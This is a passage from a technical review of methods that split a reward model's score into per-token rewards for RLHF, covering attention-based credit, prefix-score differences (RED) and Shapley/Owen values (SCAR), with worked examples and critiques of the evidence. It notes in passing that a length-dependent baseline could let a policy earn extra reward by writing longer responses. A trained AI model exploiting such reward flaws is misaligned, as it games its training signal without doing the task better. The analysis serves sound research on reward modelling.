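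Other sinks can lie inside the response. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examines 11 model families and finds sinks that form in the middle layers, and *Don't Deceive Me* (2025) cites two studies that found sinks at words that have little meaning and no fixed position. Rescaling increases such a sink's share. If the response receives 25% of the attention, including 10% that goes to a comma, the comma gets 40% of the score. Averaging over heads doesn't remove the problem, because a few heads that put nearly all their weight on one token can dominate the average.

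Those studies concern language models and small artificial tasks. *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) provides the closest evidence for reward models. Zang trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, and divided each prompt and response into ten equal stages. Attention grew fairly steadily from stage to stage when the model ranked a pair correctly, but jumped in the later stages when it ranked a pair wrongly. ABC's weights may therefore be least reliable for the responses that the reward model ranks wrongly.

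Zang also masked the text progressively from the front. The model's accuracy stayed stable at first and dropped sharply only after he had masked 80%. He concludes that the model concentrates too much on late tokens. The same result could partly support ABC, since it suggests that the late tokens contain most of what the model needs to rank two responses. But the text masked first includes the prompt, and a model can rank a pair correctly even if masking changes both scores considerably.

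### The dispute over attention as explanation

Well before ABC, researchers debated whether attention explains a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks that read text in both directions and then apply one layer of attention. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

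For the first test, they compared the attention weights with the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word, and with the change in the prediction after leaving the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 for gradients and about 0.3 for leaving words out. Without ties, a τ of 0.3 means that a random pair of words has the same order in both rankings 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The gradient and leave-one-out measures generally agreed much better with each other than with attention.

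In the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, the network gave high attention to "waste". They found weights that favoured "was" instead and produced practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. It changed predictions considerably in some cases, such as hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words indicate the diagnosis.

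Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to the second test. A network learns its attention together with its other weights, so replacing the attention alone breaks a connection that training created. The average film review in the data has 179 words, so there are many ways to combine them into the same single number. They argued that another set of attention weights doesn't make the original set meaningless, because attention can be one explanation without being the only one.

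They also tested whether attention weights are useful outside the network that produced them. They trained a simpler model that processes each word without its context and combines the words using fixed weights. On film reviews, its F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.863 with equal weights and 0.905 with the original network's attention weights. It was only 0.700 with weights from a network they had trained to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter.

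The reply supports ABC less than its title suggests. ABC can work even if other explanations exist, but it needs the weights to be roughly proportional to each token's contribution. Jain and Wallace's first test is directly relevant to this, and Wiegreffe and Pinter found its results convincing. The test found only modest agreement between the weights and two other measures of each word's influence, and both measures ignored whether that influence was positive or negative. However, the experiment with the simpler model gives a reason to expect attention shares to work better than equal shares.

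Both papers studied recurrent networks, which predate the transformer. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement in a simple network that encodes each word separately, with τ for gradients on film reviews rising to about 0.65. They suspected that attention was a poor guide in the recurrent networks because each hidden state can contain information from the whole text. In a transformer's later layers, each state can likewise contain information from all the text up to its own position. If their explanation is right, the last layer's attention weights are a poor guide to the contributions of individual words.

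Two recent papers on language models also find that attention is a weak guide to how text affects a model's behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions not to use a certain word. Attention on the forbidden word was almost the same when the model used it anyway (0.011) as when it complied (0.012). *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) measures attention much as ABC does, in the last full-attention layer and averaged over heads. It compares five texts meant to change a model's behaviour, with attention data for 36 matched cases. The text that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour. This second study is small, and neither paper tests reward models.

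Training results also vary between tasks. Li and colleagues found that ABC did worse than ordinary PPO on question answering, and suggested that attention weights don't fully capture how the reward model assigns credit.

### Later methods that use attention

Several later methods, like ABC-D, use the policy's own attention. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) does this in reinforcement learning where a program checks the answer, so there is no reward model to take attention from. The method separates heads that attend to nearby text from heads that attend across long distances, then measures how much attention each token receives from later tokens. A few "anchor" tokens receive a lot. The method adjusts the advantages to direct credit to the tokens where the model appears to plan and anchor its reasoning.

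*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) averages attention over the middle third of the layers rather than relying on the last one. This takes one additional pass through the model. It uses the average to identify the tokens that pass most information on to the final answer, and gives them a larger scaling factor in GRPO, which strengthens both rewards and penalties. GRPO still rewards all the tokens in a response or penalizes all of them, depending on whether the response scores above or below its group's average, not on where the reward scale has its zero.

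*From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) moves further from ABC with a reward model that scores attention and hidden states directly. It also describes RAL, which treats the attention distribution as the policy and optimises it with reinforcement learning.

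## Splitting the score by how it changes as the response grows

ABC has to assume that more attention means more credit, whereas RED uses the score directly. It scores the response after every token and rewards each token with the resulting change in score, which is the appending rule from the "not bad" example. Li, Chang and colleagues (2024) first described the method in *R3HF* and renamed it RED for EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing.

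### One run, a score at every token

An ordinary reward model applies its head only to the last hidden state. RED applies the same head, with the same weights, to the hidden state $h_t$ at every position:

$$r(x, y_{\le t}) = w^\top h_t + b.$$

Because no hidden state depends on later text, a single run of the model gives the scores of all the prefixes. (Encoder models such as DeBERTa, whose hidden states do depend on later text, need a separate run for each prefix.) The reward for a token is the difference between two neighbouring scores, and the constant $b$ drops out:

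$$\tilde r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{\le t-1}) = w^\top (h_t - h_{t-1}).$$

For the first token of the response, the earlier score is the head's output at the last token of the prompt, written $r(x,\varnothing)$. Adding up the rewards gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r_t = \big[r(x,y_{\le 1}) - r(x,\varnothing)\big] + \big[r(x,y_{\le 2}) - r(x,y_{\le 1})\big] + \dots + \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\le T-1})\big] = r(x,y) - r(x,\varnothing).$$

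The intermediate scores cancel, as they did for "not bad", so this is a telescoping sum. Li and colleagues write in their introduction that the token rewards add up to the original score, but their derivation gives that score minus the score of the bare prompt. The split is still sum-preserving, because the bare prompt's score doesn't depend on the response. They also tested a variant that restores the original total by spreading the prompt's score evenly over the response.

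Like ABC, RED can mix its rewards with the terminal reward. A weight $\beta_c$ between 0 and 1 sets the proportions:

$$\tilde r^{\text{mix}}_t = \beta_c\big[r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{\le t-1})\big] + (1-\beta_c)\, r^{\text{RM}}_t.$$

At $\beta_c = 0$ this is ordinary RLHF. Li and colleagues used $\beta_c = 1$ in nearly all their experiments and 0.5 for summarisation with two newer base models, LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5. They say the best value varies and takes several experiments to find.

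Their pseudocode has five steps:

1. Let the policy write a response, and record each token's log-probability under the policy and under the reference model.
2. Run the reward model on the prompt and response, and keep the score at every position.
3. Subtract from each score the one before it.
4. Make a second list with the full score at the end-of-text marker and zeros everywhere else.
5. Mix the two lists using $\beta_c$, subtract the KL penalty at each token, and give the result to the reinforcement learning algorithm.

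In the Mickey Mouse example, where the whole response scores 0.8, Li and colleagues' illustration of RED gives the largest reward to "Yes" and smaller rewards, some of them negative, to the other tokens. Some invented prefix scores show the arithmetic, with the rest of the sentence treated as one token for brevity:

| Latest addition | Score so far | Reward, $\beta_c = 1$ | Reward, $\beta_c = 0.5$ |
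|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | 0.1 | | |
| "Yes" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| rest of the sentence | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| end-of-text marker | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.35 |

The rewards add up to 0.7 in one case and 0.75 in the other. They would add up to 0.8, as in Li and colleagues' illustration, only if the prompt alone scored zero.

RED reuses the reward model's existing head and trains nothing to produce its rewards. Zhang misreads the method in his survey, writing that it uses linear regression and trains a small probe on the reward model's hidden states to predict each token's contribution. He may have been misled by Li and colleagues' remark that they treat reward prediction as a regression problem. Elsewhere in the survey, he correctly links RED to RUDDER's differences between successive predictions.

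The mistake matters because RED's head was never fitted to unfinished text. A trained probe would have been, because training it requires target values at the intermediate positions.

### What the training loss leaves open

Li and colleagues argue that the head already predicts a score from the last hidden state, so it can do the same from earlier ones without retraining. It can produce numbers there, but the Bradley-Terry loss compares only the scores at the ends of responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained with this loss on full responses may assign any value to an unfinished one. In their example, a model that scores every finished response correctly and gives zero to every unfinished one has a loss as low as that of a model with sensible prefix scores.

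With that reward model, RED would do no harm. All the differences before the last token would be zero, so the last token would get the whole score and training would proceed exactly as with the terminal reward. A reward model whose prefix scores jump arbitrarily would be worse, because RED turns every jump into a reward or a penalty.

The theorem describes what the loss allows, which may be far from what training usually produces. A reward model typically starts out as a language model and uses the same weights at every position. It may also have been trained on short responses that resemble the openings of longer ones. Its scores for unfinished text could therefore be sensible even though the loss doesn't require them to be.

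Rashid and colleagues were studying a different use of prefix scores, in which a reward model steers a language model while it writes. ARGS, a method that Khanov, Burapacheep and Li introduced in 2024, does this with an ordinary reward model and leaves the language model's weights alone. For each candidate next token $v$, it computes

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \beta\, r(x, y_{<t}, v),$$

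where $\beta$ now sets the influence of the reward model, and it picks the candidate with the highest total. All the candidates follow the same text, so subtracting the previous prefix score $r(x, y_{<t})$ from each of them wouldn't change their order. Among equally probable tokens, ARGS therefore picks the one to which RED would give the largest reward. This makes it a useful test of RED's token rewards without the complications of PPO.

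Rashid and colleagues compared ARGS with a version whose reward model was trained further on prefixes. They gave each prefix the label of the full response it came from, so a prefix of a preferred response counts as preferred. The difference between two prefix scores then reflects the probability that the first prefix leads to the better response. They judged the summaries and dialogue with a separate reward model that scored only full responses.

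| Task | Unguided | ARGS | Prefix-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (reward) | −0.11 | 1.57 | 2.06 |
| Dialogue (reward) | −1.42 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 31.7 | 29.4 | 33.2 |

On summaries and dialogue, ARGS did better than unguided generation, which would be surprising if the prefix scores were pure noise. But the unguided model sampled each word at random from the most likely candidates, while ARGS always took the top one, which may explain some of the gain. In the translation test, where both methods took the top candidate, ARGS had a lower BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) than unguided generation, although the margins of error exceed three points. Training on prefixes helped with summaries and made no difference in dialogue.

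### Tests on unfinished responses

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026), from Meta, reports the most direct measurements. Nikulkov trained seven ordinary reward models, six based on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.1, and read the head's output at intermediate tokens, as RED does. Given complete responses, the models scored the preferred one higher 83.9% to 93.5% of the time. Given only the first half of each response, they did so 48.0% to 60.1% of the time, and five of the seven were within about two points of chance.

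The first half of a response might simply not contain enough information. To test this, Nikulkov trained further models from the same starting points and on the same preference data, with two terms added to the loss. One penalises the squared difference between each prefix score and the final score,

$$\big(r(x,y_{\le t}) - r(x,y)\big)^2,$$

and the other does the same for neighbouring prefix scores. In both, training treats the later score as fixed, so that it moves the earlier score towards the later one and not the reverse. Four of the base models show the effect:

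| Base model | Full responses, ordinary | First halves, ordinary | First halves, with added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 88.9% |

Accuracy on full responses hardly changed. The first halves therefore contained plenty of information about which response people preferred, at least for pairs from the same dataset, but the ordinary models' prefix scores didn't reflect it.

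Nikulkov also measured the average squared change in score from one token to the next. These changes are the rewards that RED would assign. For the ordinary Llama model the average was 9.18, or a typical change of about 3 points per token. If one finished response scores 3 points higher than another, there is a 95% chance that people prefer it. Most of the changes must cancel over a response, since a typical prefix score was less than 4 points from the final one. With the added terms, the typical change fell to about 0.24 points.

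In one of Nikulkov's examples, the response to a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers has 10 where 8 should be. The ordinary model's score moves up and down throughout, with no clear sign of the mistake. The score of the model with the added terms drops sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovers as correct numbers follow.

This retrained model uses the same difference rule as RED, and in theory it meets the condition under which the rule is correct. Nikulkov proves that the prefix scores that minimise the added terms equal the expected final score, given the text so far. The differences between these scores would then be advantages for whatever policy wrote the training responses. In practice the prefix scores only approximate the expected final score, though the approximation improves for longer prefixes. The method also requires retraining the reward model, which RED is meant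 to avoid.

### Judging a fragment or predicting the outcome

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, cut both responses in pairs from HH-RLHF to the same length and checked whether an ordinary reward model still scored the preferred response higher. It did in 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens.

They also asked GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 which of the two fragments was better on its own. The reward models agreed with these judgements more than 65% of the time at every length. But the judges often favoured the fragment from the worse response, and at 5 tokens their choices matched the final preference less than 45% of the time. So a reward model can be fairly good at judging a fragment and still be poor at predicting how the response will turn out, which is what RED needs it to do.

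Li and colleagues also use a question about the first king of Belgium. A reward model may give "The first king of Belgium was" a low score as an incomplete, useless answer, even though a capable policy is about to produce the right name. The name "Leopold" then gets a large reward, partly for being correct and partly for completing the sentence. A wrong name would also get the reward for completing the sentence. Every candidate for the next word follows the same fragment, so the fragment's low score doesn't favour one name over another, but it inflates the reward for whichever name comes next and gives the words before it an undeserved penalty.

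Reward models can also rank short prefixes wrongly by a large margin. Xie and colleagues found that the gap between the two responses' scores widens with length. For the reward model UltraRM-13B, the gap reached 63% of its maximum after 15 tokens. At that length, reward models' rankings matched the final preference only slightly more often than chance.

Xie and colleagues' experiments with ARGS are consistent with this. On HH-RLHF with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, guidance from an ordinary reward model raised the average reward from 2.35 to 2.51, a gain about as large as the reported margins of error.

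### Whether a rough predictor is enough

Other researchers have found prefix scores more useful. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) compares a reward model's scores for partial responses with its scores for the finished ones, on 50 prompts from HH-RLHF. After the first block of tokens, the Pearson correlation (1 for a perfect straight-line relationship) was 0.51 and Kendall's τ was 0.42, which means partial and final scores put about 71% of pairs in the same order. After the third block, the Pearson correlation was 0.97 and τ was 0.84.

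These figures look better than those of Xie and colleagues or Nikulkov partly because the target is different. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* tests whether partial scores predict the reward model's own final score, while the other two studies test whether they predict which response people preferred. The model's own score is the right target for RED, because RED divides that score. But by the third block, a partial response may contain most of the finished text, which would make a high correlation almost automatic. Some prompts also lead to higher scores than others whatever the response, which raises a correlation calculated across prompts.

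*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) avoids the second weakness by comparing responses to the same prompt. It samples 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of test instructions, and finds that partial and final scores are positively correlated. This comparison is more relevant to training, because the policy learns from differences between such responses.

Even a high correlation between prefix scores and expected final scores would not ensure that RED's token rewards are accurate. Choosing between two half-written responses requires only their scores, but RED rewards each token with the small change in score between two successive prefixes. Suppose the expected final score has a standard deviation of 3 across prefixes, and each prefix score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The prefix scores would then correlate with the expected final scores at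 0.95. But if a typical token changes the expected score by only 0.2, the error in the difference between two prefix scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4, seven times the size of that change. RED's rewards would then correlate with the true advantages at only 0.14.

Real errors needn't be independent, because neighbouring prefixes differ by only one token. They probably share much of their error, and the shared part cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Nikulkov's measurements suggest that a good deal of error remains after the subtraction. In the seven ordinary models, the average squared change between neighbouring tokens was roughly a third to two thirds of the average squared distance between a prefix score and the final score. This ratio would be much smaller if scores drifted gradually towards their final value, and it was about a twentieth in the Llama model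 with the added terms.

One remedy is to assign rewards to longer units, such as sentences. When the token rewards in a sentence are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the score at its end minus the score just before it began. Only the errors in those two scores matter, however many tokens lie between them. In the invented example above, a sentence of 25 tokens with independent effects would change the expected score by about 1.0, and the correlation between the measured and true changes would rise from 0.14 for a single token to 0.58. Nikulkov also suggests combining token rewards into sentences or steps to reduce noise. The reward model's scores may also be more reliable at the end of a sentence, because it looks more like the end of a response than the middle of a phrase does.

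Li and colleagues reply that the split needn't be accurate. They offer a proof that RED leaves the advantages unchanged, and they report that training still beat the terminal reward after they added random noise to the token rewards. They considered the rewards' accuracy impossible to measure directly, because nobody knows the correct reward for a token. Instead they showed 20 people ten responses each, with the reward for every token, and asked whether the rewards were reasonable for the most important words. The participants approved 97% of them.

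This is weak evidence. The questionnaire showed one set of rewards at a time and offered only "reasonable" and "not reasonable" as answers, so we can't tell whether people would also have approved of ABC's rewards or of randomly shuffled ones. People judging a finished response also consider how well a word fits the whole text, while an advantage depends on what the policy might have written next. Checking the prefix scores against sampled completions would be more informative.

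### Reasoning in several steps

Li and colleagues write that RED is limited in multi-step reasoning because it assigns credit only to tokens and can't accurately reward each reasoning step. They say this makes it hard to improve performance in mathematics or coding without specialised data. One can add up the token rewards within a step to get a reward for that step, so the real obstacle is the reward model's score. The total is useful only if that score falls when a step is wrong, before the wrong answer appears.

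*Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) tests how well scores for partial solutions separate correct from incorrect ones, using five sets of mathematics problems unlike those in training. It compares an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model with one trained to represent the goal that a partial solution is heading towards. The second model improved steadily as it scored more of the solution, while the ordinary model's results varied much more and were generally worse. The second model's scores were still sometimes too noisy to locate the logical error.

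Training for good prefix scores doesn't solve the problem either. Nikulkov trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with the two added terms, using only labels for whether each final answer was correct. Its average F1 score was 44.9 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. A process reward model trained on labels for individual steps reached 78.3, although it had 72 billion parameters.

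## Splitting the score by blanking out parts of the response

RED only scores openings of a response, so each token's reward depends only on that token and the text before it. SCAR (Cao et al., 2025) also scores versions of the response with words missing from the beginning or the middle. It uses these scores to estimate each word's Shapley value, which is the word's average contribution to the score over all the orders in which the words could be added.

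### From fragments to rewards

The method has five steps:

1. Cut the response into $N$ consecutive units. A unit can be a token, a grammatical phrase (a "span") or a sentence.
2. Choose a set $S$ of units to keep, and fill the positions of all the others with empty spaces.
3. Run the reward model on the prompt and this partly blank response. The result is $v(S)$.
4. Repeat with other sets, and combine the scores into an estimate of each unit's Shapley value, $\phi_i$.
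5. Give $\phi_i$ to the last token of unit $i$ and zero to the unit's other tokens.

If $s_t$ is the reward that token $t$ receives in step 5, SCAR mixes it with the terminal reward:

$$\tilde r_t = \alpha\, s_t + (1-\alpha)\, r^{\text{RM}}_t, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The KL penalty stays as it was. Cao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8 for film reviews and dialogue and to 1 for summaries.

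They recommend tokens as units for very short responses, spans for medium ones and sentences for long ones. Their film reviews have 16 to 24 tokens, their summaries 53 and their dialogue responses up to 256. They find the spans with a parser, a program that groups the words of a sentence into noun phrases, verb phrases and so on. If the whole response were a single unit, its last token would get the entire score, as in ordinary RLHF.

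The film review that begins "While some scenes were" shows what the rewards look like. These are SCAR's values for the policy's continuation:

| Part of the response | Reward for each token | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "initially" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "disturbing to sit through," | −0.5, −0.1, −1.8, −0.8 | −3.2 |
| "they ultimately contributed to" | −0.2, 1.0, 0.7, 0.0 | 1.5 |
| "a deeply powerful and moving story" | 0.5, 1.8, 2.2, 0.5, 4.0, 0.7 | 9.7 |
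| full stop, end-of-text marker | 0.8, 0.0 | 0.8 |

The phrase totals are sensible, because the criticism loses 3.2 points and the praise gains 9.7. The division within the criticism is harder to defend, because "sit" gets more than three times the penalty of "disturbing", the word that expresses the criticism.

It is also unclear whether "disturbing" deserves a penalty in training. After "While some scenes were", a reader expects a criticism followed by praise. SCAR compares "disturbing" with a blank, not with the other words the policy could have written there. If those were mostly words like "boring" that usually led to worse reviews, "disturbing" would have a positive advantage.

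### Reducing the number of queries

Each unit is either present or blank, so a response with $N$ units has $2^N$ versions, and the exact Shapley values depend on all of them. Computing these values takes about a million runs of the reward model for 20 tokens and about nine quadrillion for a 53-token summary. Cao and colleagues therefore use SHAP, a software package for explaining model predictions, to compute Owen values instead.

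The Owen value is a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. A discussion of SHAP's code describes two stages: the first assigns value between groups, and the second assigns it within each group. Suppose there are $m$ groups, and unit $i$ belongs to a group $G$ with $g$ members. Its Owen value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{R}\sum_{T} \frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|T|!\,(g-|T|-1)!}{g!}\,\big[v(Q_R \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_R \cup T)\big],$$

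where $R$ runs over sets of other groups, $Q_R$ contains all the units in those groups, and $T$ runs over sets of other units in $G$. Other groups are always completely present or completely blank. This amounts to averaging over only those orders in which the members of each group join one after another.

A toy example from Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, shows the difference. They give these scores for parts of "I like apples":

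| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "I" | 0.3 |
| "like" | 0.5 |
| "apples" | 1.2 |
| "I like" | 0.9 |
| "I", "apples" | 1.3 |
| "like apples" | 1.7 |
| all three | 2.1 |

A parser would group "like apples" as the verb phrase. Of the six possible orders, two have "I" joining between "like" and "apples", and the Owen value leaves these out. "I" then adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes last, for an average of 0.35. The results for all three words are:

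| | "I" | "like" | "apples" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.32 | 0.62 | 1.17 |
| Owen value, "like apples" grouped | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Owen value, "I like" grouped | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

Koo and colleagues write that Owen values provably equal Shapley values, but their example contradicts this. SHAP's documentation claims they are equal only for linear models, in which words don't interact. The differences in the example are small because the words interact only slightly. In a response with phrases like "not bad", how the words are grouped could matter much more.

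SCAR applies the same idea to groups within groups. Suppose a tree divides the units into two halves, each half into two quarters, and so on down to single units. At every fork there are two blocks and two possible orders, as there were for "not" and "bad". To divide credit at a fork, the method scores each block without the other. It does this for every combination of the larger blocks that split off higher up, each of which can be present or blank. At depth $d$ there are $2^d$ forks with $2^d$ such combinations each, and each combination needs two scores. Adding up all the levels, plus the complete and the empty response, gives

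$$\frac{2(N^2-1)}{3} + 2$$

queries. For 16 units that is 172 instead of 65,536.

Cao and colleagues describe the cost as quadratic in $N$ without qualification, but SHAP's *Exact explainer* gives this figure only for a balanced tree. If each fork splits off a single unit, the forks near the bottom have so many combinations above them that the method requires all $2^N$ scores. "I like apples" has such a tree and requires all eight. English sentences tend to grow by adding phrases on the right, which often makes their parse trees lopsided, so a parse tree may save much less computation than a balanced one.

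SHAP also limits the number of queries. In an older copy of its code, the default limit is 500, which a balanced tree exceeds at about 28 units. The program first divides the blocks whose presence changes the score most. When it reaches the limit, it stops dividing and passes the remaining credit down to the units below. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer*, this is suitable for text, where it makes sense to give credit to a continuous passage. The limit restricts the number of queries even with a lopsided tree, but the results are then only approximate Owen values.

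Researchers who use Owen values for images have also questioned fixed groupings. *ShapBPT* (2026) argues that the groups should adapt to the data so that the attributions match what the model has learned. SCAR's parse tree adapts to the sentence, but it may not match the phrases that the reward model treats as units.

### Scores for text with holes

SCAR needs the reward model to give sensible scores to text that nobody would write. Shuyuan Zhang (2025), one of SCAR's two lead authors, argues in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* that methods which score partial responses give inaccurate rewards, because such text lies outside the reward model's training distribution. He claims that SCAR solves this problem because it assigns credit to the parts of a complete response. (A different Zhang wrote *From Reasoning to Agentic*.)

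But SCAR computes that credit from partial responses. With 16 units and a balanced tree, only 17 of the 172 versions are unbroken openings of the response, counting the empty and complete responses. The other 155 have words missing before words that remain. RED's unfinished responses at least resemble text a person might be halfway through writing. The paper on SCAR is more cautious than Zhang and lists as a limitation the assumption that the reward model can score partial text.

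The preference loss constrains the scores of responses with blanks no more than it constrains the scores of unfinished ones. Zang's masking test gives SCAR only limited support, because he masked a single stretch at the front and checked rankings, but SCAR depends on the size of each change in score. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, examined how reward models' accuracy and calibration change when the data differ from the training data. Similar measurements on text with blanks would test SCAR's assumption directly.

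A word's measured effect also depends on the filler that replaces it. Cao and colleagues use empty spaces. SHAP's text tool uses the tokenizer's mask token if there is one and "..." if there isn't. Models like GPT-2 normally have no mask token, so the tool uses the dots, which can suggest doubt, as in "the ending was ...". Part of the word's measured effect then comes from theDoubt the dots add. Computing the values with two different fillers would show how much this matters.

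One of SCAR's two advantages over RED here is that it averages over many comparisons, which reduces random errors. Suppose each score of an incomplete response has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. A RED reward then has an error of about 1.4, as before. An Owen value in a balanced tree of 16 units averages 16 differences, so its error is about 0.34. Averaging doesn't help if the reward model makes the same kind of mistake whenever text is missing, for example by treating every gap as bad grammar.

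The other advantage comes from the groups. According to SHAP, a group's total credit doesn't depend on how its members behave when separated. In the example, "like apples" gets 1.75 in total, the average of its score alone (1.7) and its effect when added to "I" (1.8). The separate scores for "like" and "apples" affect only how the two words share the 1.75. Removing a whole phrase or sentence usually leaves more natural text than removing a single word, so SCAR's totals for phrases and sentences may be more reliable than its values for tokens. That would fit the odd division of credit within "disturbing to sit through".

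### The score of an empty response

For the rewards to add up to the original score, the empty response must have a value of zero, and Cao and colleagues define it that way. But the reward model will usually give some other score, $b$, to a response that consists entirely of blanks. They compute the values with SHAP, and its code measures the score of the fully masked text and uses it as the baseline. Its values therefore add up to

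$$\sum_i \phi_i = r(x,y) - b,$$

and after mixing with the terminal reward the total is $r(x,y) - \alpha b$.

Replacing $b$ with zero in the Shapley formula would restore the exact total. This adds $b/N$ to every unit's value, regardless of what the unit contains. Cao and colleagues don't describe such a correction, and the film review doesn't show whether they made one. Its rewards add up to 9.6, while Zhang's version of the figure gives 10.0 as the terminal reward. The missing 0.4 could be the score of the blank response, but it could also come from rounding 17 values to one decimal place.

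The baseline is harmless if it's the same for every response to a prompt, like the prompt's own score in RED. But it may vary with length if each missing token leaves its own blank. Suppose every blank lowers the score by 0.1. A blank response then scores −2 with 20 tokens and −4 with 40, so at $\alpha = 1$ the rewards add up to the score plus 2 for the shorter response and plus 4 for the longer one. The policy could earn two extra points by writing 20 more tokens. SCAR fills each missing position, so its baseline can still depend on length. SHAP's text tool has an option that replaces a run of masked tokens with a single mask, which would make the baseline independent of length.

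### Credit inside a span

When the units are spans, SCAR does not score the tokens inside them separately. If "disturbing to sit through," were one span worth −3.2, the whole penalty would go to the last token, and PPO would then pass it backwards through GAE. With $\lambda = 0.95$, and leaving aside the critic's predictions, "sit" would receive −3.0 and "disturbing" −2.7. These values differ only because the words are at different distances from the end of the span. "Initially" would receive −2.6, even though it lies outside the span. Words after the span benefit because they no longer share the penalty for a criticism that came before them.

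This loss of detail isn't necessarily a disadvantage. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* argues that single tokens may be too fine a unit for assigning rewards, and trains a separate reward model to score short segments with a complete meaning. If a parser puts "not bad" in one span, we don't have to decide which word should get the 3.2 points that the two add only when they appear together. But a sentence scored as one span would get a single reward even if it contained both a false claim and a useful explanation.

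In Cao and colleagues' summarisation runs, using spans as the units led to about as much reward as using tokens and took much less computation, although they had the resources for only one run of each. A later method, SSVPO, uses reasoning steps as the units. It measures each step's contribution by reordering the steps, whereas SCAR keeps every unit in its place.

### Letting a search choose the mixture

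Koo and colleagues published a related method in April 2025. They treat attributions as noisy estimates and search for the best way to combine several of them. Besides SHAP and ABC's attention weights, they use LIME, another explanation method that blanks out parts of the text. Both SHAP and LIME approximate the reward model near a given response by a simple sum,

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i} \phi_i z_i,$$

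where $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if a mask replaces it. They choose the coefficients $\phi_i$ so that $g$ matches the reward model's scores for masked versions of the response, but they weight those versions differently.

The method then converts the coefficients into shares with a softmax and adds the terminal reward:

$$a_t = \frac{e^{\phi_t}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j}}, \qquad \tilde r_t = w_1\, a_t\, r(x,y) + w_2\, r^{\text{RM}}_t, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1.$$

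Each additional attribution adds a term with its own weight. The shares sum to one, so the rewards sum to the original score for any baseline.

The softmax removes what distinguishes SCAR from ABC, because it makes every share positive. In "not bad", the Shapley values were 1.4 for "not" and −0.4 for "bad", but the softmax turns them into shares of 0.86 and 0.14, so "bad" now gets a positive reward. If we subtract 4 from every score, including that of the empty response, the shares stay the same but the total to be split falls from 1 to −3. "Not", the word that helped most, then gets a penalty of 2.6, while "bad" gets a penalty of 0.4.

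Koo and colleagues find the weights with Bayesian optimisation, a search method suited to cases where each test takes a lot of computation. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses earlier results to predict how untested weights will perform and to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. The search then tries the weights with the largest expected improvement. It runs for 25 trials, and the first five use weights spread evenly over the possibilities. In each trial, PPO trains the policy on 80 samples with the proposed weights, and the policy's average reward on separate prompts is the trial's result. Koo and colleagues then do a full PPO run with the best weights.

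Each trial starts from the best policy found so far. This saves computing time but makes the trials hard to compare, because weights tried later start from a better-trained policy and may score higher for that reason alone. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that the results are noisy and change over time, and that 25 trials don't guarantee convergence.

They tested the method on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter reward model. They also tested it on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, with a 3-billion-parameter policy and a 1-billion-parameter reward model. In the table, "reward" is the average score on test prompts. "Wins" is the length-adjusted percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained policy's response to the starting model's. GPT-4 Turbo also scores the responses in MT-Bench, a test with multi-turn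 conversations.

| Rewards from | HH-RLHF reward | HH-RLHF wins | UltraFeedback reward | UltraFeedback wins | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | 5.94 | 48.7 | 4.35 | 57.6 | 7.17 |
| Attention (ABC) | 6.24 | 51.4 | 4.42 | 61.4 | 7.28 |
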